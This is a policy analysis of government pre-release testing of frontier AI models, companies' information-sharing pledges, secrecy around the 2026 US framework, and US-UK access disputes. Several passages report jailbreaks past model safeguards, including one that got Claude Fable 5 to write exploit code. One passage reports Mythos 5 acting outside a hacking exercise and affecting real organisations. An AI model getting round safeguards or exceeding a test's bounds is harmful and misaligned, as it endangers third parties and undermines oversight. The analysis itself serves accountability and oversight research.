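NIST wrote that the evaluations would advance safe AI "by building on" Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments. A reader could infer that Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping those commitments, since NIST would have been unlikely to mention them if it thought the companies were breaking them.

But NIST used the same words about the executive order, and two voluntary memoranda could not fulfil an order that made reporting compulsory. The sentence is also about evaluations, which the government carries out. NIST did not describe the companies sharing information, which is what they had promised to do.

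The phrase "build on" fits the companies' earlier promise of independent testing, since Anthropic and OpenAI had now gone further by agreeing to admit one particular tester.

NIST presented the tests as being in the spirit of the White House commitments, but did not judge whether the companies had kept their commitment to share information. It did not mention the Seoul commitments, which both companies had made three months earlier. Those commitments name home governments as possible evaluators, so they would have better supported a claim that the agreements fulfilled a pledge.

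### What system cards add

To check whether the institutes received "major new models", an outsider would need to know who had tested each model. System cards are the obvious source, but companies differ in how much they report in them. Anthropic's October 2024 addendum, for example, covers two models but mentions a government test of only one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the UK institute and Apollo Research under third-party testing. The entry is in the chapter on alignment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The joint reports of 2024 had not covered alignment, so the card gave the public some new information about what the UK institute was testing.

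In the same card, Anthropic thanks its outside testers for sharing their results, "often with a very rapid turnaround". The phrase probably refers to the same haste that Charnock and colleagues criticised in the UK institute's test of this model.

Google referred to unnamed "third-party external testers" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. A system card can therefore confirm that a government test took place, but if it mentions none, the institute may never have had the model, or the company may have left the test out. NIST also never defined "major", so even a complete set of cards would not show whether a company had kept to its agreement.

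### The undisclosed matters

The table lists what remained undisclosed about the arrangements and tests of 2024.

| Matter | What the public learned | What stayed undisclosed | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI | Their date and general purpose | The text | "Commercial sensitivities" |
| UK biology tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | That the UK institute had findings | The findings | None given with the announcement |
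| Other UK tests | 16 models evaluated by November 2024 | Most of the results and many of the models' names | Results "often contain sensitive material" |
| Length of access | "A limited period" | The number of days | None known |
| Depth of access | Testers used an API, and some safeguards were missing from o1 | Whether testers also saw the companies' own results | None known |
| Companies' replies | The institutes sent initial findings before release | What Anthropic and OpenAI answered | None known |
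| Effect on release | Nothing definite | Whether either company changed or delayed its model | None known |
| Refusals | MPs reported that the UK institute could not get some models | Which developers had refused | None known |

Officials acknowledged withholding only some of the undisclosed information. A NIST spokesperson gave Nextgov/FCW the reason for withholding the memoranda. Ilott and Leung explained in general terms why the UK institute could not release all its results. US AISI and UK AISI noted in the Sonnet report that the UK institute was not publishing its biology findings "at this time", which left open a later release. The other omissions may have been deliberate, or nobody may have thought the details worth including.

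Without the text of the memoranda, it is also hard to know how deep the access was. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a 2026 newsletter article, reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide models with limited or absent guardrails and that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. Yet the institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet with its built-in safeguards. Anthropic may have agreed to supply a less restricted version but not done so, or it may have supplied one that the institutes never described in public. The newsletter may also be wrong about the 2024 terms. The text of Anthropic's memorandum would rule out at least one of these possibilities.

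The effect on releases is equally uncertain. Anthropic received initial findings before it released the upgraded Sonnet, whose safeguards the testers had found easy to get round. US AISI and UK AISI referred to the model they tested by the name of the version available to customers from 22 October 2024. If the name is exact, Anthropic released the model unchanged, and any response to the findings must have been outside the model, for example in how the company monitors accounts. But the institutes also called it a "pre-deployment version", so the name may be inexact.

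Publishing a company's response doesn't have to be dangerous. CEPA could report that the vulnerabilities in GPT-5 were gone by its release without revealing how to exploit them. The public would have learned from a similar sentence about the upgraded Sonnet whether the most worrying finding of the 2024 tests had led to any response.

### More American tests and a pause in reporting

NIST did not say how many of the US institute's more than 40 evaluations it had published by May 2026. The two joint reports of 2024 are public. Axios also mentions a published evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, and *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes a later comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models. There may be other reports, but these are only a small part of the total.

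For the V4 Pro comparison, the institute used nine common public benchmarks and PortBench, its own test of porting command-line tools between programming languages. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the institute could test them without the company's permission or a confidentiality agreement. It can publish such results more freely than results about an American partner, though the public may find the results about the partner more useful.

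The government had become more open about how the tests worked and who in government might learn the results. In its May 2026 release, NIST disclosed that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, a detail missing from the 2024 announcement. It added that evaluators from across government may take part, that the agreements allow tests in classified settings, and that the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback.

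The institute then apparently stopped publishing results. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that Trump administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the president's new executive order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House directors about the press reports (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He described an order to "cease" publication, which sounds more permanent than a pause.

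It is unclear whether the institute has resumed publishing or could do so on its own authority. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The subject matter alone does not explain a complete stop in publishing, because the UK institute had published its test results on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April.

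### The framework finished in August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had completed the framework required by the June order. The tests measure how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* adds that the review is meant to let developers fix flaws before a model reaches the public.

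Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks were classified, as were the thresholds for deciding which models the framework covers. The framework itself was not classified, but the White House would not disclose it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the document on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The lawsuit concerns the 2026 framework, so even a complete victory might not reveal the 2024 memoranda.

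The first response came quickly, but officials had redacted almost all of its 132 pages, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He learned from the pages that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions.

In September, Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in the case. The administration still refused to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a little-known website, describes the government's 30 October letter and the accompanying list of documents in more detail. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages,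 and withheld them all.

| Withheld records | Pages | Legal grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and privileges for internal advice |
| A draft executive order from May 2026 | 7 | Privileges for internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could use a model early | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

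The messages about partners begin on 25 June, so officials were clearing customers for early access to a model about five weeks before they finished the framework.

The grounds for withholding the framework are open to question. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but Constantin reported in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the August report may have been wrong. The 2015 cybersecurity law covers threat information shared between companies and the government, so it seems ill-suited to a policy that officials wrote themselves. Privileges for internal advice generally protect drafts better than finished policies. The government did not claim that the framework contains confidential business information, and that claim would have been hard to make after three competitors had reviewed a draft.

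Criticism came from both parties and from outside Congress. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration about industry influence on the text, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in early November, and the framework appears to have still been unpublished in early December.

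### The reasons for secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret. A report that explains how a model helped with a dangerous virus, or exactly how testers defeated a safeguard, could help an attacker. Test questions also lose their value once they are public, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not.

Companies worry about trade secrets. Before a launch, a rival could profit from knowing that a new model exists or what it is good at. The terms of access may also be sensitive, since a developer would demand easier conditions if it learned that a competitor had negotiated them. That could be what NIST meant by "commercial sensitivities", though its spokesperson did not elaborate.

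The Frontier Model Forum also argues for confidential sharing on the grounds that it encourages candour. A government that publishes a list of tested models may also seem to endorse them. Ilott and Leung said their tests were not "government safety certificates", but a company might still advertise them that way.

The Seoul pledge provides a way to weigh these reasons. It lets companies withhold information if sharing it would increase risk or cause disproportionate commercial harm. The pledge binds companies, not governments, but these two exceptions are the closest thing to an agreed rule on what the public need not be told.

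Working attack methods and detailed biology results clearly meet the risk exception, but much of the other undisclosed information does not. Once a model has been released, for example, publishing how many days testers had with it would probably not help an attacker. Commercial sensitivity can justify withholding parts of a memorandum, but NIST withheld the entire text. Under the Seoul test, someone would have to weigh the commercial sensitivity of each clause against its value to the public. The definition of a major model would be useful to anyone checking the agreement and of little use to a competitor.

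The need for candour is a serious argument for keeping a developer's private warnings confidential, although it is not one of the Seoul exceptions. It is a much weaker reason to hide the rules for cooperation between developers and officials, since those rules contain no warnings. NIST published some of these rules in 2026, when it disclosed that developers often remove safeguards for the tests.

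Secrecy also makes the pledge difficult to check. If officials don't disclose whether a company sent them the detail it withheld from the public, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that told the government everything from one that told it nothing. Officials could solve this by confirming that a company had sent them its own test results for a particular model, without publishing them.

Keeping the 2026 framework secret also harms competition and the rule of law. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secret terms known to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and that openness would prevent avoidable mistakes. She represents the plaintiff, and nobody has shown that officials have used the framework corruptly. But small developers are at a disadvantage if they cannot read rules that OpenAI, Google and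 Anthropic saw in draft.

Allen claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, which would contradict the government's description of the framework as voluntary. If the government is right, the simplest way to answer him would be to publish the seven pages.

### What could be published safely

Once a model is on sale, most of the basic facts about its testing can be published without harm. These include the model's name, the dates of access, the subjects tested, and whether the testers had a version without safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI published several of these facts for the upgraded Sonnet and o1, but they gave Sonnet's release date as 22 October in one place and 10 October in another. The 22 October date matches the version number in Anthropic's API.

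The institutes could have published the missing facts about o1 in a short paragraph. It could have given the first and last days of their access, the date OpenAI received their findings, whether OpenAI had shown them its own results for the same risks, and whether OpenAI changed the model or its safeguards before 5 December. None of this would have revealed a test question or a method of attack. OpenAI might have objected to the last item if it had changed nothing, but the Seoul exceptions do not cover information merely because it is embarrassing.

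Some information should be published only after a delay. The name of an unreleased model can stay secret until launch, and a flaw in a safeguard can stay secret until the developer has fixed it or decided not to. In the meantime, an institute can publish an attack's success rate without describing the technique. The UK institute seems to have done something like this in the Sonnet report, where it labeled one set of safeguard results only "Known Attack #1".

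Other material should probably stay secret indefinitely, such as private test questions, results that bear directly on building a biological weapon, and anything that reveals what intelligence agencies know about an adversary. It is harder to decide how much to disclose about the 2026 framework's classified thresholds. Developers could train a model to score just below a threshold if they knew the exact figure, but without any information about it they can't tell whether the government wants to see their model. Officials could publish a general description of the abilities that concern them and give the precise figures in confidence to any developer whose model might qualify, including those that never saw the draft.

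## How outsiders have judged compliance

Companies and officials publish little about what they tell each other, so outsiders judging compliance must decide how to treat missing evidence. In the most detailed study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit for anything they had not made public. Readers can easily check these scores, but a low score may only mean that a company did not disclose what it had done.

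### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the text. They applied these to all sixteen signatories, making 480 decisions. They judged each company on what it had published by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, blog posts and usage policies.

Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed and settled the other 117. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so the scorers got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. On a single point, such as whether Google shared information with government, another pair of careful readers might well have decided differently.

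OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. These totals are a poor measure of what companies told governments, because they also cover things such as watermarking and rewards for finding bugs. Fourteen companies got full marks on watermarking, many because they made no images or audio to watermark.

### The four indicators on sharing

The White House pledge accounts for four of the 30 indicators.

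| Indicator | Companies that met it | What earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Joins a forum or mechanism | 16 of 16 | Membership of NIST's consortium |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, except for Stability AI |
| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 | A memorandum with the US institute |

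The companies earned 34 of a possible 64 points (four indicators for sixteen companies), an average of 53%. Without the forum indicator, which every company met, they earned 18 of 48, or 37.5%.

One of these points looks like a mistake. In their chart of scores, the researchers give Scale AI a point for sharing information with other companies, but in their notes they withhold it because Scale AI's partnerships were commercial. If the notes are right, the averages fall to 51.6% and 35.4%.

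Companies earned 30 of the 34 points by belonging to an organisation. Sixteen came from membership of the consortium. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum each earned two more for belonging to it, and IBM and Salesforce each earned one through the AI Alliance, another industry group.

The study's points for the Frontier Model Forum are generous. Under its criteria, a forum for sharing risk information had to handle sensitive, non-public information and restrict what members did with it, but the Forum's members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the study's cut-off. They may have exchanged warnings informally before then, though the researchers give no example.

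### Loose duties and precise ones

The one firm duty in the White House pledge, joining a forum, was precise, but a company could fulfil it without disclosing anything. The phrase "work toward information sharing" was closer to what officials wanted, but it was so loose that the researchers had to decide for themselves what would satisfy it. Only two companies met their standard for sharing with government, and several others would have met a more lenient one.

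The Seoul text requires companies to publish a safety framework by early 2025, a precise duty that takes some work to meet. When *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* appeared in 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. That is an unimpressive result for a promise with a deadline. The precise wording did not secure compliance, but it made the failures plain because anyone can check whether a framework exists.

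Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part. The researchers praise a web page on which Anthropic matches its actions to its commitments, but they do not accept every claim on it.

### Why a memorandum earned the point

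In an appendix, the researchers set out four conditions for sharing information with government. The information must not be public. It must concern trust and safety risks, the capabilities of AI systems, or attempts to circumvent the safeguards of the company's models. The main purpose must be to advance trust and safety. The company must share the information through a "sustained and proactive mechanism".

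The last condition excluded much ordinary contact with officials. Senate testimony did not count, because the companies had not initiated it and it was not ongoing. Selling services to federal agencies did not count either, so Microsoft, Palantir and Scale AI received no credit for their government contracts.

OpenAI and Anthropic passed because their memoranda gave the US institute direct access to their models to assess risks. An agreement covering each company's major new models is clearly a sustained mechanism. It is less clear whether the agreements met the conditions about information, because NIST has not published the text and the researchers could not check what either company had to disclose.

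A company that let officials test one model but refused to answer their questions would have scored the same as one that also handed over all its own test results. A company could apparently even have signed an agreement in the last week of December, shared nothing by the cut-off and still earned the point. Both companies had let testers in by then, so the score is not absurd. But it shows only that a channel for sharing information existed. If the pledge is read in light of its purpose, what matters is what officials learned through that channel.

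The researchers were stricter with Meta, which claimed to have fulfilled the pledge by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. They counted this as public reporting but not as sharing. Their reading is better, because the sixth commitment already covers public reports, and the second, on sharing, would add almost nothing if publication satisfied it. Meta did have an argument, though, since the pledge does not require the shared information to be secret.

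### Sharing that went uncounted

The other fourteen companies scored zero for sharing with government. Google scored zero because it had described no specific, sustained way of sharing information, only conferences and other meetings where it may not have disclosed anything new.

But Google DeepMind had reportedly given the UK institute early access to Gemini Ultra, and Ilott and Leung had named the company as a testing partner before the study's cut-off. The indicator was not limited to the US government. The researchers considered Inflection's submission to the British government, but rejected it because they found no sign that it contained non-public information.

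The omission is probably due to the rule that evidence had to come from the company itself. But the researchers did not apply that rule strictly, since they cite NIST for the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. A British official's statement about Google DeepMind seems to be as good a source as an American agency's statement about Anthropic. Google might still have failed, because a few tests without an announced agreement may not amount to a sustained mechanism. Even so, its score of zero is doubtful, and it does not mean that Google told governments nothing.

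The study would also not have counted private briefings or the test results that Biden's executive order required companies to send to the Commerce Department. Excluding those results makes sense because the study covers voluntary promises, but private briefings are the kind of sharing the pledge describes.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company may have fulfilled the others privately, and that some companies may lack the authority to reveal what they shared with a government. They defend their approach by arguing that the promises were public and prominent, and that companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also thought it fairer to exclude leaks and press reports, because each company could then control its own score by deciding what to publish.

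These are good reasons for measuring how well companies account for their promises, but weaker reasons for inferring that a company with a low score broke its word. The low scores do have some support from another source. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about the commitments, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on red-teaming or watermarks. The companies could have described their private sharing to her in general terms, but apparently said little about it.

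### The accusation over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments with one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, called the release "experimental" and said the company had already run safety tests and would describe them at the production launch. TIME reported that Google had by then opened the model to all its free users. When Fortune (2025) asked that month whether the UK or US institute had evaluated the model, Google's spokesperson did not address the question.

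The first model card came 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document detailing its evaluations. The document reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* on 29 August 2025 with the signatures of 60 parliamentarians. They included peers, MPs and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and three more have signed since. The letter accuses Google DeepMind of breaching paragraph VIII of the Seoul pledge, on explaining the role of outsiders. It asks the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for its safety reports, and say which government agencies and other outsiders test each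 model and when.

In its reply, which Nolan also quoted, Google said that its models undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after 25 March, although its reply suggested that the institute had tested the model before its release. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers.

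The late access was not itself a breach. According to the letter, Google committed to tests before deployment with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate", but paragraph I does not require a company to arrange outside tests. The late access was still a step back from what Google had reportedly done with Gemini Ultra a year earlier.

The accusation under paragraph VIII was much stronger. Google supplied most of the missing information when it answered TIME, but that was five months after the release. Paragraph VIII sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it eventually complied, but this is a poor defence because the company had left a direct question unanswered in April.

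Fortune treated the missing model card as a breach of the sixth White House commitment, which is to publish reports on major new models and is separate from the sharing pledge. Neither the letter nor Google's reply shows whether the company privately told British or American officials about the model's risks.

The argument over the word "experimental" also affects how to judge early access in general. If a public release does not count as deployment while the company calls it experimental, a government test that begins weeks later could still count as "pre-deployment" testing. The letter's definition is the sensible one because an attacker can use an experimental model as soon as it is online.

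Google's safety reporting was not obviously worse than its rivals'. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool that year, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 when the letter appeared. Joseph Miller, the campaign group's director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because of its proximity; DeepMind is based in London.

### Government testing in the AI Safety Index

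A more recent scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, collected information on 37 indicators for seven outside experts to grade. It also sent each company a survey, and five responded. The survey can reveal facts that a company has not published elsewhere, which Wang and colleagues' method could not.

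One indicator concerns outside testing before release. The table gives the evidence for five American developers.

| Company and model | Government testers named | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | US and UK institutes | Early versions and final candidates for release. The UK institute also saw unpublished details of safeguards. |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK institute | Pre-release versions, with the model's full written reasoning for some tests |
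| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | Private testers could use the model with safety filters off |
| Meta, Muse Spark | None | Private testers could use a version without training to refuse harmful requests |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | No details |

The entry for OpenAI is the most useful for judging the pledges, because it describes the information OpenAI shared as well as the access it gave. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the written reasoning of the models that do the monitoring. This is much closer to sharing risk information than giving API access is. The entry does not mention what users had tried to defeat the safeguards, though OpenAI may have shared that too.

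Outside testers of OpenAI's models had more time than some earlier testers. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks, but OpenAI did not say which tester had it, so the figure may not apply to either government.

A missing name in the table is weak evidence that no test took place. Anthropic had an agreement with the US institute throughout this period, so American officials may have tested Claude Opus 4.7 without Anthropic mentioning it. Google DeepMind signed its American agreement only four weeks before the evidence cut-off. It named the same three private testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and again did not make clear whether any government was involved.

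The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful. Its letter grades need more caution than the underlying evidence. For "information sharing", it gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. Only one of the ten indicators behind these grades specifically covers notifying governments, and it concerns serious incidents. Others include answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The institute says its indicator on the Seoul commitments measures whether companies develop safety frameworks, not whether they send governments the detail they withhold from the public. A company could therefore raise its grade considerably without giving governments any new information.

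The index also shows that testing done before a public release can still be late. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it reported that testers finished only "after some period of broad internal use". During that time, its own staff could have discovered a dangerous capability before officials had a chance to.

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one of the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI had already agreed in Seoul that it should share non-public details of this kind with trusted actors. The recommendation suggests that, two years later, the reviewers had found no firm promise to do so in OpenAI's own framework.

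## Who decides which government sees a model first

In 2024, developers chose which governments could test their models early, and no government is known to have stopped a company from giving a model to another country's institute. By September 2026, the US government had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them.

### What the companies wanted in 2024

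Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico in April 2024 that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction. He said Meta's "principal relationship" was with the US institute. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in the same article that early testing was very difficult to implement.

Clark's objection was practical, and Anthropic and the UK institute had largely overcome it two months later, when the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. Clegg's objection was about authority. If every country where people use a model tested it before release, the developer would have to meet dozens of timetables, and any tester might leak the model. That is a fair reason to let one government test on behalf of the others, and the participants at Bletchley had partly accepted it when they tied each government's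 role to models from its own country.

Meta's conduct weakens Clegg's argument for refusing the British access, because there is no sign that Meta gave the Americans access instead. When Clegg spoke, the US institute had not announced an access agreement with any developer, and Meta reportedly still had no such agreement in June 2026.

Other companies made different choices. Although Altman wanted testing at a national level, OpenAI had agreements with both institutes by September 2024, and Google had reportedly gone to the British first. As long as companies could choose, a government refused by one developer might still get access from another.

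### The executive order of June 2026

If a developer followed President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, American officials would normally see its model before any foreign institute did. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give federal officials access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". That release may come months before the public launch.

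The framework sets a maximum of thirty days for early access, so a developer could give officials two days and stay within the wording. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are covered based only on their hacking ability. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not be covered.

The order also has developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. It does not mention foreign governments, and no official criteria for a trusted partner are public, so the UK institute cannot know whether it could qualify. The Federation of American Scientists recommended that NIST publish criteria. It also objected that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and judges which models meet it. It suggested that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors.

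On paper, all this is voluntary. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the framework as voluntary in form with mandatory implications. This view gained support that summer, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, according to GMX's *White House tells OpenAI to limit release of newest model*.

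In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of that article, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Choosing who may use a model is not quite the same as approving its release, but the two barely differ when only chosen partners get the model.

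### The export controls on two Anthropic models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two Anthropic models through export controls, which no company could decline. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The controls, imposed on 12 June, barred foreign nationals from using either, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

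The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its comparison is right, the technique gave attackers little they couldn't already get from other models.

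Early access had not prevented the crisis. According to Anthropic's account in Quartz (2026), the US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The Amazon technique was much narrower, so the testers were not necessarily wrong. Still, a government that had already tested the model changed its mind because of new information about it.

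That information came from a company that had signed the White House pledge, and it concerned an attempt to circumvent safeguards, one of the pledge's three subjects. It is not known who gave the report to the government. If Amazon did, the information reached officials roughly as the pledge intended, and Anthropic lost two products for almost three weeks. Other developers may conclude that telling officials about weaknesses in their own models is risky. The Frontier Model Forum had warned that companies share less if they fear penalties.

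### Whether access under pressure fulfils a voluntary pledge

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it would give designated US government agencies expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. Its engineers would work alongside the testers. Anthropic also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the fixes, and send them its threat reports before publication. It offered computing power for government tests and research.

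These promises are much stronger than the 2023 pledge to "work toward information sharing". They cover how people try to defeat a company's safeguards in practice, which officials could not learn from the o1 test. Anthropic still decides which jailbreaks are significant and which models advance the frontier, but an official could now point to a specific promise if the company withheld a serious jailbreak.

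A company that grants access under pressure can still fulfil the pledge, which sets no conditions on motive, just as a borrower who repays a debt only under threat of a lawsuit has still repaid it. The White House presented the 2023 commitments as a step towards binding rules, so it can hardly have meant that government pressure would void them. If the purpose was for officials to learn about dangers, the information they receive matters more than the company's reasons for sharing it.

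Access given under pressure is poor evidence that voluntary pledges work, because outsiders cannot tell what the company would have done without the pressure. Anthropic had already been working with American officials on early tests for nearly two years, so the export controls can explain only the expansion of that work. Anthropic also said that strong regulation should apply the same rules to all frontier developers.

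Access is harder to call voluntary when a developer does not know the terms and so cannot make an informed choice to take part. The White House briefed only a handful of firms on its unpublished framework, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that others might stay out because they knew too little about it.

A government that can take a product off the market also gains influence over who else sees it. The White House pledge envisaged sharing information among "companies and governments", which implies more than one government. Under the 2026 arrangements, a company could share more with the US government than it had promised, while sharing less with the British government at the US government's request.

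### The withholding of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved members of Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. The Financial Times reported in early September that the UK institute had not received the model before release, although comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's account, including British officials' fears that American developers were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration.

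Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. In its launch announcement, quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Anthropic said that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. But the UK institute had earlier been able to test Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction to American users, as Ticong pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

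On 24 September, Politico reported a more likely cause. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to questions, Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

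Speaking to Politico, a senior American official defended the request, saying that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners.

This makes some sense. A model that finds software flaws quickly is most dangerous to organisations that have not yet fixed theirs, and a head start would help American agencies fix their own. A British test adds little to the danger unless someone leaks the model or the test goes wrong, as one had recently. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise at the UK institute, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had left internet access on, which was then its normal practice,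 and the safeguards against hacking requests were off. American officials are not known to have cited the incident, and American developers had reported similar failures in their own tests.

The stated reason fits the timing less well. American organisations had been using Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico published its article, so US agencies had already had time to test it. The agencies may have needed longer to repair their systems than to test the model. They may also have wanted to limit a powerful tool to American users for a while, as British officials feared.

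The claim about "every new frontier model" is also doubtful, at least if it means that the British always had to wait until after release. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 before its June launch and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release around the start of September. The official could still be right if American agencies tested each model first. The policy would then concern the order of testing, and a developer that left enough time could satisfy both governments before release.

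It is unclear whether the US government had made its request by the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. The company may have held the model back before anyone asked, but that is less likely because the launch announcement mentions coordination with the government. Anthropic is not known to have received a legal order this time and could probably have refused. But refusing would have been risky, because the government had barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models less than three months earlier.

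The number of other models the UK institute missed is also uncertain. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated these as the models covered by the request and wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice in a month. The evidence for the second refusal is weaker, because Stan names only Mythos 5.1 as a model the institute did not receive.

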